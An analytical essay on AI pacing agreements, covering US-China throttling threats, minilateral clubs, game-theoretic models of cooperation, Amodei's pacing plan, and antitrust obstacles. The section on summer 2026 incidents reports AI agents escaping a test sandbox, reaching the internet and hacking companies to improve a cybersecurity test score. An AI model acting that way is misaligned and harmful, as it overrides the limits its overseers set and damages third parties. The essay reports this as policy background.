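In March 2025, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that the rational response to China's progress was international collaboration. By October 2026 they wanted Washington to back up the offer with a threat. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a pacing deal that binds both countries. Throttling here means deliberately holding back China's AI progress, most obviously by restricting its access to chips. For the threat to produce a deal, four things have to be true:

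1. China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so an offer alone won't do.
2. The United States can slow China's AI development substantially.
3. Beijing would prefer a mutual deal to racing under that handicap.
4. Beijing believes that Washington would throttle if it refused, and would stop if it agreed.

The claim about second place is plausible, and it would rule out even an equal speed limit. If both countries slowed to half their present speed, China would stay behind, and its seven-month lag would become fourteen months. A ceiling on capability would let China catch up, but the United States would have to wait and give up its lead. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the American advantage is large. Both views could be right if a large American lead makes China willing to negotiate but China would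 sign only if it expected that lead to disappear.

The evidence is mixed on whether throttling would work. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls under Biden, says in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that controls on chipmaking tools have left Chinese chips "a couple of generations behind". Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that limits on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Anthropic blames smuggling, remote access and copying for the short lag. If that is right, stricter enforcement might do more than past controls have, but it has not been tried.

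In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) questions whether the United States needs to slow China's AI development before slowing its own. Vagle argues that the fear of China winning if America slows down is based on a misreading of China's capabilities. If that's correct, the United States could start with a modest slowdown and keep the threat in reserve.

The remaining conditions concern what Beijing wants and expects. Suppose it values racing without further restrictions at 5, a mutual deal at 4, racing while throttled at 2, and slowing down while throttled anyway at 1. Without a threat, it prefers to race. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to throttling if it refuses, and *q* the probability that it escapes throttling if it agrees. Refusing is worth 5 − 3*p* and agreeing is worth 1 + 3*q*, so Beijing signs only if

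*p* + *q* > 4/3.

Even if refusal is certain to bring throttling (*p* = 1), Beijing needs a more than one-third chance of relief (*q* > 1/3) to agree. If *p* is only 0.7, *q* has to be above 0.63. If Beijing expects the same controls whatever it does, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so it refuses, and the controls give no leverage however much they hurt.

American policy gives Beijing reasons to doubt the threat and the promise. The newsletter AI Central reports that Washington tightened its chip controls every year under Biden, published a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, withdrew it in May and relaxed some restrictions that December. A month later, the administration reopened H200 sales while Congress was considering limits on remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described these as "mixed signals". Estevez expected no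 major changes in 2026 because of a deal between Trump and Xi, but November's rule was a major change.

China can also make threats, since much of the world depends on it for rare earths and magnets. It is unclear how much leverage this gives Beijing over the chip industry. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, one speaker doubted that Beijing could enforce a licensing rule against TSMC, which may have a large stockpile and whose chips China needs. But Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls, which lowers *p*.

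The promise to stop is probably harder to believe than the threat. Speaking of China's lag in the technologies that matter most, Chhabra told the Senate that the prime question was "how America can keep it that way for as long as possible". In a Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts concluded that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. State media have an interest in saying so, but a policy whose stated purpose is a lasting American lead makes the claim easy to believe. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that a deal needs mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. But even a purely self-interested government has to estimate whether the other side will keep its promise.

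Some analysts would therefore keep chips out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that existential risks shouldn't be used as bargaining leverage. It also reports that a Chinese account linked to state television had warned that safety talks might be another attempt at containment.

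That seems right for an incident channel, which requires little of either side. In a pause, both sides would have to give up a great deal, and Beijing would want something in return. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that China doesn't want the chips Trump has offered. China would probably be more interested in chipmaking machines, but selling them would do the most to end the dependence that gives Washington its leverage.

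## Small clubs that admit others later

A threat to withhold chips would influence Beijing only if it expected relief after agreeing to a deal. A minilateral club, which is an agreement among the few parties needed to achieve an effect, makes that relief a standing rule. The club reserves benefits for members or penalizes outsiders, and an outsider can escape the penalty by accepting the terms.

According to *New Multilateralism*, the political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím popularized it. Naím (2009) wanted governments to strike deals among the few countries whose actions matter and then admit any other country willing to follow the rules. He called the smallest number of countries needed for the largest possible effect the "magic number" and expected it to vary greatly between problems.

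A dominant coalition, like the two large developers in the earlier example, bears the burden itself and lets everyone else free ride, whereas a club puts free riders at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage gave the followers enough reason to join, a slowdown in AI could outlast the leaders' head start.

### Why agreements without penalties stay small

No outside authority can punish a country for leaving a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if every member prefers to stay. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. They attract many members only when cooperation would gain them little.

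To see why, suppose ten identical countries each decide how much effort to put into safety. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, and a country that makes *x* units gives up *x*²/2 to do so. On its own, a country makes one unit. If *m* countries agree to do what is best for them jointly, each makes *m* units, because a unit is worth *m* to the group. When one of them leaves, it goes back to one unit and the others cut their effort to *m* − 1 units each.

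| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without any agreement, each country gets 9.5. All ten would be far better off in a group of ten, but each would do even better by leaving it, since the other nine would still make nine units each. A member of a group of *m* countries stays only if (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3) ≤ 0, which rules out any group larger than three. This limit does not depend on the total number of countries, so stable groups would be just as small among a hundred countries as among ten, and each group would cover much less of the problem.

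Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "small coalition paradox" and reports that more realistic models of climate policy reproduce it. He also links the size of the shortfall to the effective number of actors. If countries differ only in size and don't cooperate, their average effort as a fraction of the best level equals the sum of their squared shares of world output. Nordhaus puts this fraction at about 12%, which means an effective number of about eight countries. Ten equal countries would reach 10%, or 20% if they formed five pairs.

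The temptation to leave also grows with the gains from cooperation. In the table, a country gains 1.5 by leaving a group of four and 31.5 by leaving a group of ten. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that large gains from cooperation call for stiff penalties, which countries often won't impose because doing so would hurt them too.

Repeated dealings help less than in the cartel model, where a single breach starts an endless price war. Real governments would be tempted to forgive the offender and sign a new agreement, so a government that expects this has little to fear from a breach. Barrett finds that two parties can sustain full cooperation even if they can renegotiate, but three or more may not be able to. On this account, adding a third party makes a particularly large difference.

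Countries can get more members to join a treaty by asking less of each one. Barrett contrasts treaties that are "narrow but deep" with ones that are "broad but shallow", and thinks the shallow kind can be better when wider participation lowers the total cost. Even a treaty with full membership may therefore involve free riding, with every member doing too little.

### What a penalty changes

Nordhaus proposed that countries with an agreed minimum carbon price put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without one. Under tit-for-tat, members would instead punish pollution by polluting more themselves. A small tariff costs the outsider money and, in Nordhaus's model, leaves the countries that levy it slightly better off, so they have no reason to waive it.

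In one example, the target price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would cost it a net $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff on outsiders. About 70% of that difference comes from the United States' gain from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, which would shrink as those countries joined.

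Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

| Target carbon price | Tariff on outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four tested | None | No region joins |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 regions join |
| $25 | 3% or more | The club achieves all the potential gains |
| $50 | 6% | 13 of 15 regions join |
| $100 | 10% | Some regions still stay out |

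At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target. Most regions found it cheaper to pay the tariff than to cut emissions that deeply, and because the club had few members, the tariff applied to little of the other regions' trade. Similarly, a penalty strong enough to make AI developers test their models might be much too weak to make them pause, so a club that demanded a pause could restrain developers less than one that asked for testing.

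The results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to amend trade law to forbid retaliation, but China could respond to a penalty over AI by restricting rare earths, and no court could stop it. An AI club's main penalty, withholding chips, would also cost its members more than a tariff because their suppliers would lose sales.

A penalty for staying out that grows with the number of members can make a club hard to start but easy to expand. Suppose joining costs a country 10 and each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 2. With three members, staying out costs 6, so nobody else joins, but with six members it costs 12, so every other country joins. Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others have.

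### Growing in stages

In 1998, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that an organisation will achieve deeper cooperation if it admits the most committed states first and the others in order of commitment than if it starts with everyone. Suppose five governments want developers to test new models for 90, 80, 60, 30 and 10 days. If all five have to agree on one rule, they may get only 10 days. If the two that want the longest tests start alone, they can settle on 80 days, and each of the others must then accept 80 or stay out.

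That works only if newcomers can't rewrite the rule after they join, and if membership is worth the extra testing to them. Without a benefit for joining or a penalty for staying out, the government that wanted 10 days wouldn't join.

Michael Gilligan pointed out in 2004 that a treaty can add members without losing depth if members can make different commitments. In the example, the keenest government could promise 90 days and the most reluctant one 10, and admitting the reluctant one would not weaken anyone else's promise. The trade-off between breadth and depth appears when a treaty sets the same level for everyone. Different commitments suit safety testing, but not a ban on publishing dangerous models, because a single exempt member could defeat the ban.

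Some experimental evidence supports slow growth. Roberto Weber (2006) used a weakest-link game like the one described earlier, in which fixed pairs had done far better than large groups. He started with pairs and gradually added players until the groups had twelve members. Groups that started with twelve members fell to low effort. Several of the groups that grew slowly kept their effort well above that, provided the newcomers had seen how the earlier members played. Newcomers who hadn't seen this tended to bring the effort down.

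So a club probably needs a visible record of good conduct before it expands. For AI companies, prospective members would need to see evidence that the founders had tested their models or kept to a waiting period. A report to a founder's own board would not be enough. But Weber's players were in an assurance game, where no one has a reason to cheat once they trust one another. Slow growth can build that trust, but in a prisoner's dilemma a member that joins late is as tempted to cheat as it would have been at the start.

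### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of a club that grew to include everyone is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most importantly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty could not take effect until it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. This protected the first countries to ratify from bearing the cost while large competitors avoided it, and ensured that the club would be big enough for its penalties to be effective. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

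Members had to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett argues that other countries believed this threat because members would have wanted to carry it out. If members had cut production but kept importing from outsiders, production would have moved to factories outside the club. Such "leakage" usually undermines an agreement, but here the fear of it gave members a reason to enforce the agreement. The threat was so effective that members never had to use the treaty's option to ban trade in goods made using the chemicals. When Russia later warned that it would not comply, the other parties only had to hint that they would restrict its trade.

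The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members created a fund to pay these countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett thinks the payments also made the sanctions look fair, because countries that cared less about ozone were not forced to pay for a benefit that mattered mainly to others.

Membership became universal in 2009, and the terms got stricter as more countries joined. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Within five years, the members had agreed to end that use almost entirely by 1996. An agreement can evidently gain members and become stricter over time, although the arrival of cheaper substitutes helped in this case.

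Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. AI development is about as concentrated, but most of the other conditions for coordination are worse.

| Ozone agreement | AI |
|---|---|
| Producers could sell a substitute | A slower or weaker model doesn't replace a stronger one |
| Members could stop chemicals at the border | They can stop chips, but people can copy a model over the internet |
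| Trade bans protected members' own industries | Chip bans cost members sales |
| Governments could measure tons produced and used | They can partly measure computing power, but there is no agreed measure of safety |
| CFCs had little military value | Both leading countries want AI for their armed forces |

The lack of a substitute is probably the biggest problem. DuPont could obey the treaty and stay in the same business, but an AI company that delays its best model has nothing equivalent to sell. Testing is closer to the ozone case than a pause is, because a company that tests its models can still release them.

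An AI treaty could copy the two-thirds threshold, but its effect would depend on what the threshold measured. Of the 107 notable models counted earlier, just over 67% came from countries other than China, so a treaty using that count could take effect without China only if every other country in the count joined. If the threshold measured computing power, the United States might reach two thirds by itself.

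### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei proposed the most prominent plan in the 2026 debate for expanding a small club in stages. That summer, Fortune (2026) had reported that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the labs wanted the government to hold all of them to the same rules. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the labs to work together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

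Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, citing the growing role of AI in building AI and a serious security incident at OpenAI:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
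3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI quickly followed. Amodei allows that the steps might happen in a different order, but the proposed order makes sense because one company can take the first step alone, and evaluators inside the labs would make the next promises easier to verify. It also starts with companies in democracies, where laws could back the agreement.

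Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators would do much to restrain AI companies. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because governments require banks to admit them and can fine banks for misbehaving. An evaluator whose access depends on the company has no such power, and one who is paid a fifth as much as the company staff working alongside them may soon apply for a job there. This is a serious weakness, though even imperfect evaluators could see much more than rivals and governments can now.

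The step from democracies to the whole world is the hardest to explain in terms of clubs. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. That limit applies to a dominant coalition, whereas a club would have to change what China wants to do. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the third step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". As with throttling, controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to join. China would gain only the other members' restraint and a lower risk of disaster, and it could get much of both without joining.

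### Speed limits in law

The November essay outlined five elements of a law for frontier developers: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in the financial newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and that the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a release. Amodei now prefers to hold back models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than cap the computing power that companies use for research.

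The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Parekh adds that it is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If a company trained four such models a year, its researchers would do without the newest one for a total of 56 days under the 14-day rule, and 240 to 360 days under the proposed law. They could still use older models, so their work would be delayed by far fewer days than that.

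Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer grossly inadequate, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving through thick fog near a precipice. Two weeks would indeed do very little to reduce risk directly. The offer has more value as a founder's first move, because Anthropic gives something up and rivals can easily copy it. It is unclear whether they will. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes but, by Parekh's account, named no waiting period, no enforcement and no role for government.

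A law would bind every developer in the United States, including those that would never join a voluntary club. It could also affect foreign developers if it required anyone selling to American customers to comply. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in the midterms, are preparing AI legislation for 2027, but a bill would need President Trump's signature.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law would be another obstacle for companies that wanted to start without a new law, because it exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

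American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as one of these. Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

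The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Of the versions that Alaga and Schuett described, Felstead considers a direct contract among developers the most dangerous and voluntary pausing fairly safe, because the companies haven't agreed to anything. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend than a direct contract, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

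The list of signatories can be short because a few companies dominate the market, but that dominance also makes an agreement among them more likely to look like a cartel. A court would be less likely to object to a small club of minor developers, but such a club would achieve very little.

Legal uncertainty alone may deter companies from coordinating. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination are legal. Lawfare suggested in March 2026 that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help, but Felstead notes that federal restraint doesn't bind state attorneys general, and companies could face private lawsuits for triple damages.

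Critics suspect that the companies are using safety as an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). Amodei had written that it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions. Secret deals on prices are less likely when officials are present, but the leading companies can still agree on rules that newcomers can't afford to meet.

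Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that specifies when developers must stop. A company that stops because the law requires it isn't conspiring with its competitors. The statute would also give evaluators the authority that Karpf says they lack. If Congress passed one, the companies would have little need for their own club, and the problem would become getting other countries to adopt similar laws.

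### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting minimum standards of AI oversight. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Similar arrangements already exist for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering.

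Certifying countries keeps the number of parties down as AI spreads. If China has fifteen capable developers, the organisation still deals with one government, and a sixteenth would add work for that government but not another party to the agreement. But the plan also depends on governments being honest about their own companies, which is where rivals trust each other least. It covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out the military systems that worry governments most.

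The import ban looks difficult to enforce. Nordhaus rejected tariffs based on the carbon content of each product because they would be complicated and would persuade few countries to join. Working out whether someone used uncertified AI to design a car or write its software would be at least as hard as measuring the car's carbon content. A uniform tariff or a ban on chip sales would be cruder but much easier to apply.

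Certification also requires the main powers to support one organisation, and they have been building separate ones. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and presented it as open to all and especially useful to developing countries. That December, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of partners including Japan and South Korea that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Both offer members benefits, but neither began as an agreement to slow AI down.

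Rival clubs weaken each other's penalties for staying out. Suppose meeting a club's safety standard would cost a country 10, and losing access to the members' chips and markets would cost it 15, so it joins. If a rival club can replace 40% of what the country would lose, exclusion costs only 9, which is less than the cost of meeting the standard, and the country stays out. Each club may then be tempted to lower its standards to attract members. Two blocs could make a later agreement simpler, since their leaders could negotiate for everyone, but only if the leaders want an agreement.

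### When outsiders see a cartel

A club of technologically advanced states that restricts chips and sets the rules can look to outsiders like an attempt to keep them behind. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might attack American interests or act against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent. In that case, a penalty intended to bring China into an agreement could provoke the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September might reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but it gives Beijing no assurance about the club's purpose.

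Naím's answer is that the founders should let others join later. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) complained that he and the bloggers who responded to him had largely ignored whether small deals would be legal and legitimate. Open membership settles only part of that, because latecomers still have to accept rules the founders wrote. The ozone treaty handled this better than most, because it offered poor countries extra time and money as well as threatening them. An AI club could offer computing power or access to the best models in return for safety testing.

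Barrett's later paper *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) cautioned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Agreements on AI could be divided in a similar way. China shares an interest in keeping biological weapons out of terrorists' hands, so it might accept the same terms as other members in a club that tests models for that danger. It has much less reason to join a club that limits the pace of development while it is behind, unless membership also gives it access to chips it can't otherwise buy.

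## Whether shared fear can hold many parties together

A club uses rewards and penalties to make an agreement worth keeping. Fear can sometimes have the same effect. If each party believes that breaking the agreement would cause a disaster that it would suffer too, it doesn't need to be rewarded or punished to comply. The leaders who avoided a war over Cuba in 1962 shared this kind of fear. If fear of AI worked the same way, the number of companies and states that had to agree might matter much less.

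### How a common danger changes the game

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gained 1 by rushing a model out, whatever its rival did. Suppose both developers come to believe that a rushed model could cause a catastrophe with an expected cost of *D* to each of them, and that a second rushed model would add nothing to the danger. Rushing still gains a developer 1. If its rival is testing, though, rushing also brings on a loss of *D* that would not otherwise have happened. If its rival is rushing, that loss is coming anyway. A developer that thinks its rival will test with probability *P* therefore does better to test if

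*DP* ≥ 1.

If *D* is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, however much the parties trust each other. If *D* is above 1, it is an assurance game, in which it is an equilibrium for both parties to test and also for both to rush.

With more parties, *P* becomes the probability that all the others test. The table shows how confident a party must be that each of the others will test, if they decide independently.

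| Expected loss (*D*) | Two parties | Five parties | Ten parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 84% |
| 20 | 5% | 47% | 72% |

More fear helps a group of any size coordinate, but it doesn't cancel the effect of having more parties. Ten parties facing a loss of 20 need more confidence in each other than two parties facing a loss of 2.

The table probably makes coordination among large groups look harder than it is. An incident that frightens one developer is likely to frighten the others, so their decisions aren't independent. Some agreements can also work without every party. With ten parties and a *D* of 2, the confidence needed in each falls from 93% to 82% if the agreement still works with one of the others missing, and to 71% with two missing.

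The result also depends on how the danger arises. If each rushed model added its own separate risk, as with ordinary accidents, a developer that was afraid enough would find testing worthwhile whatever its rivals did, and trust would hardly matter.

### Groups that could lose everything

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether a larger risk makes people cooperate. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

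Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of the ten facing a 50% risk and none of the ten facing a 10% risk.

If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each student kept the other €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and only €4 at 90%. The groups facing a 10% risk therefore had little reason to pay, which helps explain why they failed. At 90%, students could expect to keep five times as much if everyone paid as if nobody did. Fear of losing the money made success possible, but half of these groups still failed, even with only six members each.

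*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models this kind of game with group size also varying. Players in a large population tend to copy whoever is doing better. They meet in groups, and a group with too few contributors risks losing everything. Contributing benefits a player only if the chance that it tips the group over the target, multiplied by that risk, exceeds the fraction of the player's money that it costs.

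Suppose a contribution costs a tenth of a player's money, half the group must contribute to avert the risk of disaster, and each other player has a 50% chance of contributing. Contributing then pays if the risk is above 27% in a group of four, 44% in a group of twelve, and 87% in a group of 48. The risk must be higher in a larger group because each member's contribution is less likely to decide whether enough people contribute.

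Santos and Pacheco conclude that several agreements within small groups may achieve more than a world summit. That conclusion doesn't carry over well to AI. In their model, a group that reaches its target is safe whatever the other groups do, but five cautious countries would not be safe from an AI catastrophe that began in a sixth. Small-group agreements are better suited to defensive work, such as neighbouring countries securing a shared power grid.

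### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran a similar game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged contributions, but neither was binding.

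Eight of ten groups reached the 150-chip threshold. In a second version, players knew only that failure would cost them between €10 and €20, and all ten groups succeeded. In a third, they knew the cost but only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Those groups bought 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. When both the cost and the threshold were uncertain, the groups did about as badly.

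When the threshold is known, every member's share is decisive. If nine members buy 15 chips each, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk and gets 5 cents back, but an expensive chip costs €1, even though it is worth €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

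Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five versions of the game in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* to find out how much uncertainty this enforcement can withstand. Their theory predicted that cooperation would hold if the range of possible thresholds was less than about 16 chips wide and collapse if it was wider.

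| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the third row, an expensive chip is worth less than it costs, and no group escaped. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made people more honest about their pledges but didn't save any group. If AI is similar, better measurements of its dangers might not improve cooperation much until they are quite precise.

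The number of players doesn't affect the dividing line in this model, but it still affects the result. In the 2012 games with a known threshold, 2 of the 200 players gave much less than they had pledged, and each caused their group to fail. If 1% of players behave like that, about 10% of ten-player groups and about 39% of fifty-player groups will include at least one.

Even an uncertain threshold may be better for cooperation than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when damage only builds up gradually.

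Negotiators could instead agree on an artificial threshold, such as a particular test result. That would settle what counts as a breach, but a developer that went slightly past the threshold would suffer no harm unless the real danger happened to start there, so the others would still have to punish it themselves.

### The incidents and the letter of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its model training. By early August, Anthropic's models had also broken out and attacked real organisations,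 according to a statement by the Democratic congressman Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

People disagreed about whether the OpenAI incident had crossed a danger threshold. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a risk rated "critical" is supposed to halt development until stronger controls are ready. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI did shut down the research model involved and restrict access to it.

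A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within another week, it had more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In the text, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they describe every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

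Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. But it could just as well be an assurance game, because the statement doesn't show what a lab would do if it were certain all the others were slowing down.

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, a critic, wrote of the companies that "They could just stop." The objection has some force against chief executives, but it doesn't prove that their fear is fake, because in an assurance game even a thoroughly frightened developer rushes if it expects its rivals to. The letter doesn't settle whether the fear is real, since signing it required very little.

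### Four labs agree in a day

On 12 September, Amodei published the three-step plan for slowing down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, so the number of labs did not prevent agreement in principle. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles to actually slowing down as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

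Amodei argued for a speed limit on the grounds that a country going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. Modest terms can make an assurance game easier. Suppose a mild slowdown prevents half the expected loss of 2 but takes away only a quarter of what a developer gains by rushing. The confidence a developer needs that all the others will comply then falls from 50% to 25%. With ten parties, that means 86% confidence in each of the others instead of 93%. If the mild slowdown prevents only a tenth of the loss, however, even certainty that the others will comply is not enough.

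Mark Zuckerberg didn't join the other chief executives. In July, on the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, he had complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". In September, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that every lab already has the incentive to move only as fast as it can train its models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months for safety reasons without asking others to go first.

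If Zuckerberg is right, labs need neither trust nor an agreement, because being careful is in each lab's interest whatever its rivals do. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that ignores instructions. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and most of the victims would never have been its customers.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted AI companies to "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to those companies, so a slowdown would hurt it more directly than most companies.

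How much these dissenters matter depends on how many holdouts a slowdown can work with. Nvidia doesn't train the leading models, and Meta is slightly behind the frontier, so the three leaders could slow down for a few months without either company joining. If the slowdown lasted long enough for Meta to catch up, Meta's refusal could end it.

### What companies had done by December

| Step | Who took it | Effect on the pace of development |
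|---|---|---|
| Paused training after the July breach | OpenAI | Temporary |
| Delayed the Muse agent by several months | Meta | Delayed a release, not research |
| Committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None directly |
| Began waiting 14 days before using a new model to build the next | Anthropic | Small |
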